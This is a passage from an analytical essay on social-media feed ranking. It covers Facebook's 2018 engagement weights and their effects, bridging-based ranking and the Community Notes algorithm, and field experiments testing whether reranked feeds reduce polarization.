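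Objectives don't always conflict. Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, cites music playlists where choosing songs that fit well together sometimes also made the recommendations more accurate. Before arguing about trade-offs, a company should check whether its current setting is on the frontier, since Facebook's was not.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

When Mark Zuckerberg announced the new goal in January 2018, he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher, and that it would favour friends and family over publishers. His examples were a friend asking for advice, a friend asking for travel tips, and "a news article or video prompting lots of discussion",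 although the last need not involve friends.

Facebook also had a commercial reason that it did not announce. Hagey and Horwitz reported it in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had disclosed. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. The two motives were compatible because, as an employee said in a training video, people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

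The team had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Respondents cared more about who had responded to them than about how they had responded. Many put little value on having a post reshared, which they saw as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

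The team also looked at experiments that had given some posts extra likes and others extra comments, and used them to estimate how many more posts the authors went on to write. The weights therefore partly measured what kept people posting, which is a different thing from what a conversation was worth to those in it. The final scale for early 2018 was:

- a like: 1 point;
- a reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text: 5 points;
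- a "significant" comment, message or reshare: 30 points.

A comment needed roughly five different words to count as significant. Metz reports that accepting an invitation to an event earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to the two people's relationship, by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

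The next table applies the scale to two invented posts, before any multiplier. Facebook used the points to measure how well the new ranking was working. The feed had to use predicted interactions, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Interaction | Points each | Family photo: number | Points | Divisive post: number | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Reaction | 5 | 6 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
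| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 15 | 450 |
| Total | | | 130 | | 560 |

The divisive post easily outscores the photo with a quarter of the likes. It would still score higher, 168 to 130, if all its interactions were between strangers and all those on the photo were between friends.

Suppose that 15 of the divisive post's 20 reactions are angry and that Facebook counts those for nothing. The post loses 75 points and still has 485. Cutting a significant comment from 30 points to 5 narrows the gap far more, even with angry reactions back at full value, because the post's 13 extra comments account for 390 points of its original 430-point lead. The photo then scores 80 and the divisive post 185. The photo scores higher only if both weights fall. If angry reactions count for nothing, a comment must be worth less than about 2.7 points.

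The formula gave a five-word insult the same 30 points as a congratulation. Facebook later planned to stop counting bullying and engagement bait, according to the index of leaked documents in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. It had also tried to measure connection more directly. Merrill and Oremus describe experiments in which Facebook showed some people's posts more often to randomly chosen friends, then checked whether each pair stayed in touch after the experiment ended. Weights based on such tests would have favoured the comments that keep friends talking.

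### What the change did

By Facebook's own measures of activity, the change worked. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 research note that said time spent on the News Feed rose. Both may be right if people watched fewer videos elsewhere on Facebook. But in India the change reduced daily use on Android phones, and by September 2018 Facebook was mixing more video back into the feed in 11 countries. By early 2019 its ranking team had decided that the metric no longer helped to increase visits.

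There was much less evidence that users were better off. People found posts from close friends more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, but in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Comparisons with a holdback group are better evidence, because both groups lived through the same news and scandals. One such test found a 0.5% rise in the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating. Cunningham and colleagues report that another surveyed 100,000 people after six months and found no difference in well-being. If the two groups were the same size, that survey should have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, but holdback groups are usually smaller, which would make it less sensitive. On this evidence, the change did not measurably achieve its stated aim.

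Publishers noticed the new incentives within months. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals were struggling. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. But that November, a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks. The researcher also checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

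Political parties told Facebook the same thing. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Parties have an incentive to blame an algorithm for their own choices, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

Outside evidence suggests but does not prove that Facebook's 2018 algorithm change benefited Republican groups. A study reported by UPI (2022) found that people in the United States shared posts by local Republican parties twice as often as posts by local Democratic parties in 2019, although the Democrats posted more. The researchers told Engadget that they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm (*Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*). *Analyzing News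 Engagement on Facebook* (2024), which examines several years of engagement with news links, does not establish the mechanism either.

### Downstream MSI and the angry reaction

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the trouble to a term called "downstream MSI", after the initials of meaningful social interactions. It raised a post in someone's feed if other people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. In simplified form:

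score = predicted points from this viewer + (chance that this viewer reshares × predicted points further down the chain)

Suppose one post is likely to bring 3 points from the viewer and another is likely to bring 2. If the viewer has a 1% chance of resharing the second post, and a reshare would lead to 300 points among strangers, the second post gains 3 points and ranks above the first, with 5 points to 3. The viewer then sees the post they are less likely to respond to because of the argument it may start among strangers. Researchers had already found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshares.

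In spring 2020 Facebook removed the term for posts about politics and health, after tests showed that less false content spread without it. The integrity team, which works on content quality, wanted to go further. According to Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposal, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This made MSI, a metric Facebook had adopted to improve people's social lives, a limit on safety changes.

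Limiting the fix to certain subjects meant Facebook had to recognise those subjects first, and its classifier for political posts missed many of them in countries at high risk of violence. Facebook's internal announcement *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* set out a month-long test, in most of those countries, of removing the term for all posts. The test also included slowing down posts that were spreading fast and demoting those already reshared at least twice. These measures don't require anyone to judge what a post says, so they work in languages where a company has few moderators.

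Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction more slowly. An angry reaction counted as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020, before Facebook cut it to zero that autumn and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each. Facebook's researchers had known since 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Zuckerberg had encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, but those clicks led Facebook to show them more of it.

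After the cut, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and Merrill and Oremus report that users' activity did not change. Facebook had gained on one objective without losing on the other, so its old setting was not on the Pareto frontier. The benefit is notable because angry reactions were so rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes. It is consistent with the calculation for the two posts, in which comments account for most of the score. In 2021 Facebook also removed the boost that political posts received for predicted comments and shares.

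### Facebook's reply

Facebook disputed both the importance of the change and the motives journalists ascribed to it. A spokeswoman told Metz that it was no "sea change", because the feed already took account of likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested several versions before launch. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States were growing long before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames polarization as a whole on the formula, but it doesn't address what parties and publishers said about their own posts.

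In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then a Facebook vice president, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively to suggest that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. He argued that a company may reject a proposed fix because its drawbacks are too great, without having ignored the problem. Stepanov's account is consistent with this, but the drawback Zuckerberg named was a loss of MSI, and Clegg did not discuss the formula. Lars Backstrom, the engineering executive in charge of ranking, came closest to conceding the point when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had an integrity team to limit the damage.

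A former member of that team gave a better reason for caution in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. Many of the leaked documents are posts on an internal message board where anyone could comment, and those who did often had no part in the decision. This weakens the more dramatic quotations, such as one employee's claim that the change had polarized their mother. It matters less for the point values and test results, which come from notes on how the metric worked and what effects it had.

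## Rewarding posts that appeal across divided groups

Bridging ranks a post higher when otherwise divided groups both value it. Facebook's formula accounted for how many people responded to a post and how well they knew each other, but not for whether they usually disagreed. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) proposed bridging as a counterweight to ranking by engagement, which rewards politicians and journalists for dividing people.

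In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define the goal as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides. The usual proxy is "diverse approval", meaning approval from people who would normally disagree. Simply showing people more posts by their opponents is a different approach, and it can make them more hostile.

### How bridging differs from majority approval

Suppose 70% of a platform's users belong to one group and 30% to another.

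| Post | Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Average over all users | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| B | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The average for post A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so a feed sorted by average approval puts it first. An author on such a platform can ignore the smaller group, because a post that delights the whole larger group and nobody else still scores 0.70. A simple bridging formula takes the lower figure instead:

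bridging score = the smaller of (approval in group 1, approval in group 2)

Now B comes first, and authors can raise a post's score only by winning over whichever group likes it less.

Ranking by the minimum is strict. A post C approved by 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group would rank below B, although it is far more popular overall and does almost as well in the smaller group. Multiplying the two approval rates is less strict and puts C first, with 0.48, compared with 0.30 for B and 0.09 for A. The choice between these formulas depends on how much high approval in one group should make up for low approval in the other. Both formulas require the platform to know which group each person belongs to and to get enough ratings of each post from the smaller group.

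### The Community Notes algorithm

Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, works out the divide from people's ratings. Users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Its main model predicts each rating as

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

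The rater intercept measures how lenient a person is. The two factors are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line, which the model finds by putting people who rate alike close together. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that remains after the model has accounted for leniency and shared viewpoint.

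In a simplified example, 70% of a note's raters have a factor of +1 and the other 30% have −1. The overall mean is 0.25, and no rater is unusually lenient.

| Note | Rating from the +1 camp | Rating from the −1 camp | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Shared | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.45 |

The partisan note has the higher average rating, but the model attributes the gap between the camps to the note's factor. It predicts 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 1.00 for one camp and 0.25 + 0.30 − 0.45 = 0.10 for the other. The note's intercept depends on the midpoint between the camps' ratings, regardless of how many raters each camp has.

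According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X currently requires a note intercept of at least 0.40 and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and applies several other checks. The shared note passes and the partisan one fails. Notes with an intercept of −0.08 or below get the status "not helpful" (*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026), and those in between wait for more ratings. Using a midpoint is less strict than using the minimum. In this example, ratings of 1.00 from one camp and 0.30 from the other would just meet the intercept and factor requirements.

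A note that only one camp has rated is harder to judge, since its raters might like it for its quality or its politics. X's model attributes most of this support to politics, because its fitting process penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors. If only the +1 camp rates a note, and everyone gives it 1.00, the note's factor and intercept must together account for a rating 0.75 above the mean. The total penalty is lowest with a factor of 0.625 and an intercept of 0.125, so the note fails on both.

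The penalty also means that a good note needs many ratings. Laprevotte shows that, approximately,

note intercept = average approval left unexplained by the other terms × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

A note with an average of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with 0.5 needs 36. This prevents a few lucky or coordinated ratings from getting a note published on X, but it also holds back many good notes. Laprevotte reconstructed the scores of 529,847 waiting notes that met the main model's other requirements, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no ratings that counted after their first day.

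### Speed, coverage and spread

X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte. Other estimates of the delay vary with the sample and the method. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median of more than 15 hours, while Fortune (2025) reported a study that found an average of 14 days, down from more than 100 days in 2022. A few very late notes can greatly raise an average. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the first note typically took 10.4 hours to appear and a verdict took another 7.2 hours, and that 87.9% of notes never got a verdict.

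Laprevotte cites studies in which visible notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. But notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a post would have had 1,000 reshares, and a note appears after 800 and halves the rest, the total falls by 10%, to 900. X shows a note on only about 9% of the posts for which someone has proposed one. If all those posts were equally popular, notes would reduce their total reshares by about 1%.

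Notes don't seem to reduce later misleading posts by the people they correct, either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts received a visible note with users whose posts had proposed notes that never appeared, over the four weeks before and after, and found no detectable drop in misleading posts.

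The main problem is now a shortage of ratings rather than notes. X began accepting notes written by AI in 2025, and in the first three weeks of May 2026 eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator. People still rate the notes, so faster writing gives the same raters more notes to review. Small language communities have the fewest raters. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of notes overall, but that the gap disappeared after they adjusted for the number of ratings.

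Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not, and a broad sample of raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X published. The rule missed a quarter of the notes that X published. For notes that both published, it was typically only 0.9 hours faster, which suggests that most of the delay comes from waiting for people to write and rate notes.

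Community Notes has the worst coverage where a correction might matter most. In June 2026, a false claim spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 votes. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that users wrote fifty notes correcting the claim, but none appeared because raters could not agree. Lowering the threshold would allow more notes to appear, but ISD warns that publishing more of them on controversial subjects could erode trust in the whole system.

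Meta uses the same principle in the United States, according to its *Community Notes*. Laprevotte reports that Meta had published only 6% of proposed notes. X has also applied bridging to posts themselves by testing a label for those that people with different perspectives like.

### Scoring posts against a written definition

In a second family of methods, a language model scores each post against a written definition from social science, so no ratings are needed. Jia and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, applying it to anti-democratic attitudes, which political scientists already measured with surveys. They turned parts of the survey measure, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, into instructions for the model. They compared the model's scores with human judgements,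 then used the scores to rank a feed and tested the feed on people.

Suppose the model rates a post from 1 to 3 on each of eight such attitudes. A post that insults the other party and rejects any cooperation with it might get 3 on two of them and 1 on the other six, for a total of 12. The ranking formula then subtracts a penalty:

score = predicted engagement − (weight × anti-democratic score)

Anyone can read and dispute the definition, which is harder with a pattern learned from clicks. But political scientists validated their questions on people's attitudes, and applying them to posts requires distinguishing a post that makes a threat from one that quotes a threat to condemn it. The choice of definition also matters. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence, so a designer who measured only animosity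 would have considered it a success.

Language models can also estimate whether a post would appeal to people in divided groups. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings, which together slightly reduced affective polarization. In one, called Diverse Approval, a language model judged whether both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". This ranking depends on how well the model can guess what an average Republican or Democrat thinks. Another ranking used classifiers to favour posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.

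Jia and colleagues suggested extending the method to other values, such as mental health and self-expression. Later systems let users choose the values. Alexandria, a 2025 browser extension, offers classifiers for 78 values and reorders a person's X feed by the ones they select. Letting users choose partly addresses the charge of paternalism, but Ovadya argues that it is not enough, because people who enjoy attacks on their opponents can choose a feed full of them, and politicians still gain by making such attacks. Ovadya would let people choose any ranking that includes some bridging, just as a manufacturer can sell any car that meets safety standards.

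### Objections to bridging

Bridging rewards posts that nobody objects to. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that puppy videos would win approval on all sides without improving political discussion. Community Notes similarly favours less divisive topics. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27% of notes about scams and fraud but only about 7% of those about elections or immigration. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest combining diverse approval with signals that favour more substantial posts. The Diverse Approval ranking uses a simpler safeguard, replacing posts about political or social issues only with other posts about such issues, though it may still favour the political subjects that are easiest to agree on.

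A more serious objection is that bridging can silence a minority with a just grievance. Suppose 95% of the smaller group approve of a post about how the police treat them, but only 20% of the larger group do. The post's average is 0.43 and its lower score is 0.20, so bridging ranks it even further behind post B than majority approval does. Using the lower score lets the smaller group hold back posts it dislikes but doesn't help it get heard. Bridging can also reward a prejudice that both groups share against a third.

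Ovadya and Thorburn reply that the aim is to make conflict more productive, not to remove it, and accept that some divides may not be worth bridging. Ovadya concedes that a heavy-handed version could stifle activism, and calls for research on distinguishing constructive from destructive conflict. Until that research succeeds, a formula based on approval gives an uncomfortable truth and an insult the same low score if one side rejects both. Ovadya would also have citizens' assemblies, representative samples of the people affected, decide what feeds should reward. That makes the decision more legitimate, but 70% of a representative assembly would come from the larger group. A designer can reduce the risk by making bridging only one term in the value model and checking whether minority authors lose reach.

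On X, a Community Notes contributor's standing rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues that this pushes raters in the minority towards the majority view, and proposes giving more weight to raters who are consistent than to those who agree with the outcome.

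The result also depends on which divide the designer chooses. Suppose users on the left and on the right are each split into those who trust public institutions and those who don't, making four equal groups. If 90% of the trusting users and 30% of the distrustful users on each side approve of a post, its approval is 60% on both the left and the right, so there is no political gap. But when the same post is scored across the divide over trust, the lower approval rate is only 30%.

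Community Notes places raters on a single line. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared that line with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it largely follows the divide between left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found a second divide, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding it improved predictions of ratings that weren't used to fit the model, while adding a third divide barely improved them.

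They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely split left from right. X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second divide, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second line to the model would not by itself get more of the latter published, because their intercepts stay low. X would have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or either one, which is more lenient. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging one divide may deepen another and recommend tracking several measures. That would reveal the problem, but someone would still have to decide which divides matter.

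Finally, coordinated raters can manipulate the scores, and blocking a post takes less effort than promoting one because only one side has to reject it. Suppose 1,000 people have rated post B, 300 of them from the smaller group. If 100 fake accounts pose as members of that group and reject the post, its average falls from 0.55 to 0.50, but its lower score falls to 0.41. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of their choice.

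People have tried this on X. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim by an account called Shadow of Ezra and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

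Ovadya and Thorburn reply that fake accounts already distort other rankings and that similar defences may work here, though they don't know whether bridging is easier or harder to attack. Meta counts a contributor's ratings only after they have submitted ten, which makes fake accounts slower to set up but does little to stop real followers acting together. Laprevotte's rule publishes a note only if it would still qualify after one more rating, however hostile. A designer could require notes to withstand more hostile ratings, but each increase would also delay honest notes.

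## Testing a changed feed: what the field experiments found

To learn whether a new ranking makes people less hostile, researchers have to change some people's feeds and leave others alone. They should choose at random who gets the new feed, because people who picked it might have been calmer to begin with. They should also announce which outcomes they will judge it by before they see any data, a practice called preregistration. If a ranking has no effect and researchers test ten unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, they have about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. Without preregistration, they could report only the significant results.

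A sound test also lasts for months, because users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, according to industry experience that Stray and colleagues cite. Researchers should record how much people use the platform as well as what they think, since a ranking can't help people who have stopped reading the feed.

Effects that pass from one user to another are harder to measure. Suppose a ranking lowers people's hostility by 4 points directly, and by another 2 if all their friends have it too, because the friends post fewer attacks. Launching it for everyone would lower hostility by 6 points, but a test on a few thousand strangers scattered across the country would measure only the direct 4. So would a test on a random half of a platform's users, because people in both halves would have about half their friends on the new ranking, and the resulting 1-point drop in each group would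 cancel out in the comparison. To measure all 6 points, researchers have to assign whole communities with few ties between them to one feed or the other, which usually requires the platform's help.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues reported in March 2026, meets most of these conditions. It included 9,386 people and ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a US presidential election. When a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, a browser extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The control group's posts also went to the server but came back unchanged, so every group waited equally long for the page.

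Each of the five new rankings had about 1,300 to 1,450 users, and the control group had about twice as many. Three of the rankings had won a contest judged by academics, and the researchers chose the first two in this list themselves:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and respect.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
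- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative backing a Democrat.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

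The table shows how each group changed relative to the control group. The first two columns are in standard deviations, and the rest are in minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on Reddit | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
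| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | −0.22† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | −0.14 | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | −0.20† | +0.32† |

The polarization measure combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, participants rated their own side about 40 degrees warmer than the other, and the new rankings narrowed that gap by 1.5 degrees. American polarization has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this reverses roughly two and a half years of growth. The effect was statistically significant on the combined measure but fell just short on the thermometers alone. About half of the improvement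 came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which most designers trying to bring people together don't intend.

All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, but the study doesn't show which works best. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* for entrants, groups of 1,500 would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and the largest effect was less than half that. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the bridging formulas that Community Notes popularized, had the smallest effect. This is weak evidence against bridging, because the ranking's designers had not checked the language model's guesses about partisans' views against the views of real partisans.

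### Time spent and user experience

On their computers, participants averaged about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. The pooled changes are therefore a fall of about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and a rise of 11% on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could become better for society without losing business. They say in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they don't know why X differed.

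But the pooled times probably don't describe all five rankings. Averaging the five separate results for X gives an increase of 0.13 minutes, well below the pooled figure of 0.32. The pooled figures are almost identical to those the paper gives for the two reordering rankings alone, which started in early September. The other three started in October. The statistical model compares people only with others who enrolled on the same date and have reached the same stage of the study on the same day, which would leave few control participants to compare with people in the three later rankings. A company considering Diverse Approval would learn more from the table's separate result for that ranking, which shows that time on X fell by half a minute.

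The new feeds also made people's experiences slightly worse. The researchers measured this with questions from the Neely Social Media Index, an ongoing survey about using each platform. The questions covered whether, in the past two weeks, people had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, saw something that affected them negatively, or saw content they considered bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts they may have wanted. News and posts that contradict people's beliefs can be upsetting. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization almost as much as Add News without a significant decline in experience, so it is the more promising of the two to develop.

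Well-being did not change. Participants rated statements such as "I have felt calm and relaxed", and the estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.04. This rules out all but very small effects on well-being, at least from this amount of exposure. The study also found no significant change in empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained more news. Trust in strangers rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. This was a secondary outcome, and the rise is surprising because such trust usually changes slowly.

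### How far to trust the result

Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes and found significant changes in polarization, user experience and time on the platforms. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, three or more false alarms would occur only about 1% of the time, so the rankings probably changed something. It is less certain that they changed polarization. A strict correction for ten outcomes lowers the accepted risk of a false alarm for each one from 5% to 0.5%. The decline in user experience meets that threshold, but the drop in polarization doesn't. Even if the true effect on polarization is exactly 0.027, an identical study would find it significant at the 5% level only about 60% of the time.

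The researchers contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, but many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed the first survey, and only 3,739 answered the last one, in January. Dropout would bias the comparison if the new feeds had driven away a particular kind of person. The researchers found no sign of this, since people in the treated and control groups answered the later surveys at almost the same rate and had similar characteristics. But the findings apply to people patient enough to stay in such a study. The risk of dropout also limited what the contest could test, because its organisers warned entrants against any change that would make people want to leave.

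The exposure was shorter and lighter than "six months on three platforms" suggests. The last survey came about four months after the first two rankings started and a little over three months after the others. Participants who answered only the November survey had used some of the new Facebook feeds for a week or two. The extension worked only on computers, so the researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use there, and participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. Among people who hadn't used X before the changes began, polarization fell by 0.015 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.03. That result is compatible with either no effect or the full effect, so a designer at Facebook can't assume that the finding carries over.

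Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking, because it would reach people's phones, less polarized people would share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists would adapt to what the feed rewards. The first reason is sound, but the other two are plausible and untested, and Facebook's experience after 2018 shows that people who post also adapt in ways designers don't intend. The team also argues that a ranking can run indefinitely, whereas the effects of one-off exercises, such as watching a video or talking to an opponent, wear off after narrowing the partisan gap by 5.4 degrees on average. Some members of the team are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky, a smaller rival of X that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. These feeds would let them see how people behave when they choose such a ranking.

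### Hiding hostile posts, and adding them

An earlier experiment on X made a narrower change and found a larger effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) applied to live feeds the language-model instructions that Jia and colleagues had written for eight anti-democratic attitudes. A political post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. About a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds met this threshold. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer in July and August 2024.

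The researchers left the feeds unchanged for three days, then ran two parallel experiments for seven days, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, raising exposure by 23%.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
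|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed after the experiment (degrees) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed (degrees) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while reading, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while reading, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The estimates of warmth after each experiment are imprecise. The first, for example, could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But chance would rarely produce significant effects in the predicted direction in both experiments. Democrats and Republicans responded alike, and three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

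The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. The change in warmth remained, but the researchers asked about it the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether it lasted another week. Stray and colleagues call their 1.5-degree change similar to this 2.1-degree one, but Piccardi and colleagues asked only about warmth toward the other party, while the Challenge measured the gap in warmth between the two parties.

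Accounts of the effect on engagement differ. The 2024 version of the study found no significant change in visits, time, likes or reposts. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In that version, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog adds that they responded to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw. One would expect this if the ranking removed posts that kept people scrolling without pleasing them, but the company still loses some of their time on the site.

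### Switching the whole algorithm off

Before these experiments, the best evidence suggested that changing a feed had no effect on people's politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta made several changes to users' Facebook and Instagram feeds. They replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, removed reshared posts and political adverts, and showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. The chronological feed greatly altered how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, so too small a change can't explain the null result.

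Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

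| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14† | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11† | no significant change |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08† | no significant change |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12† | no significant change |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | no significant change | no significant change |
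| Well-being | no significant change | no significant change |

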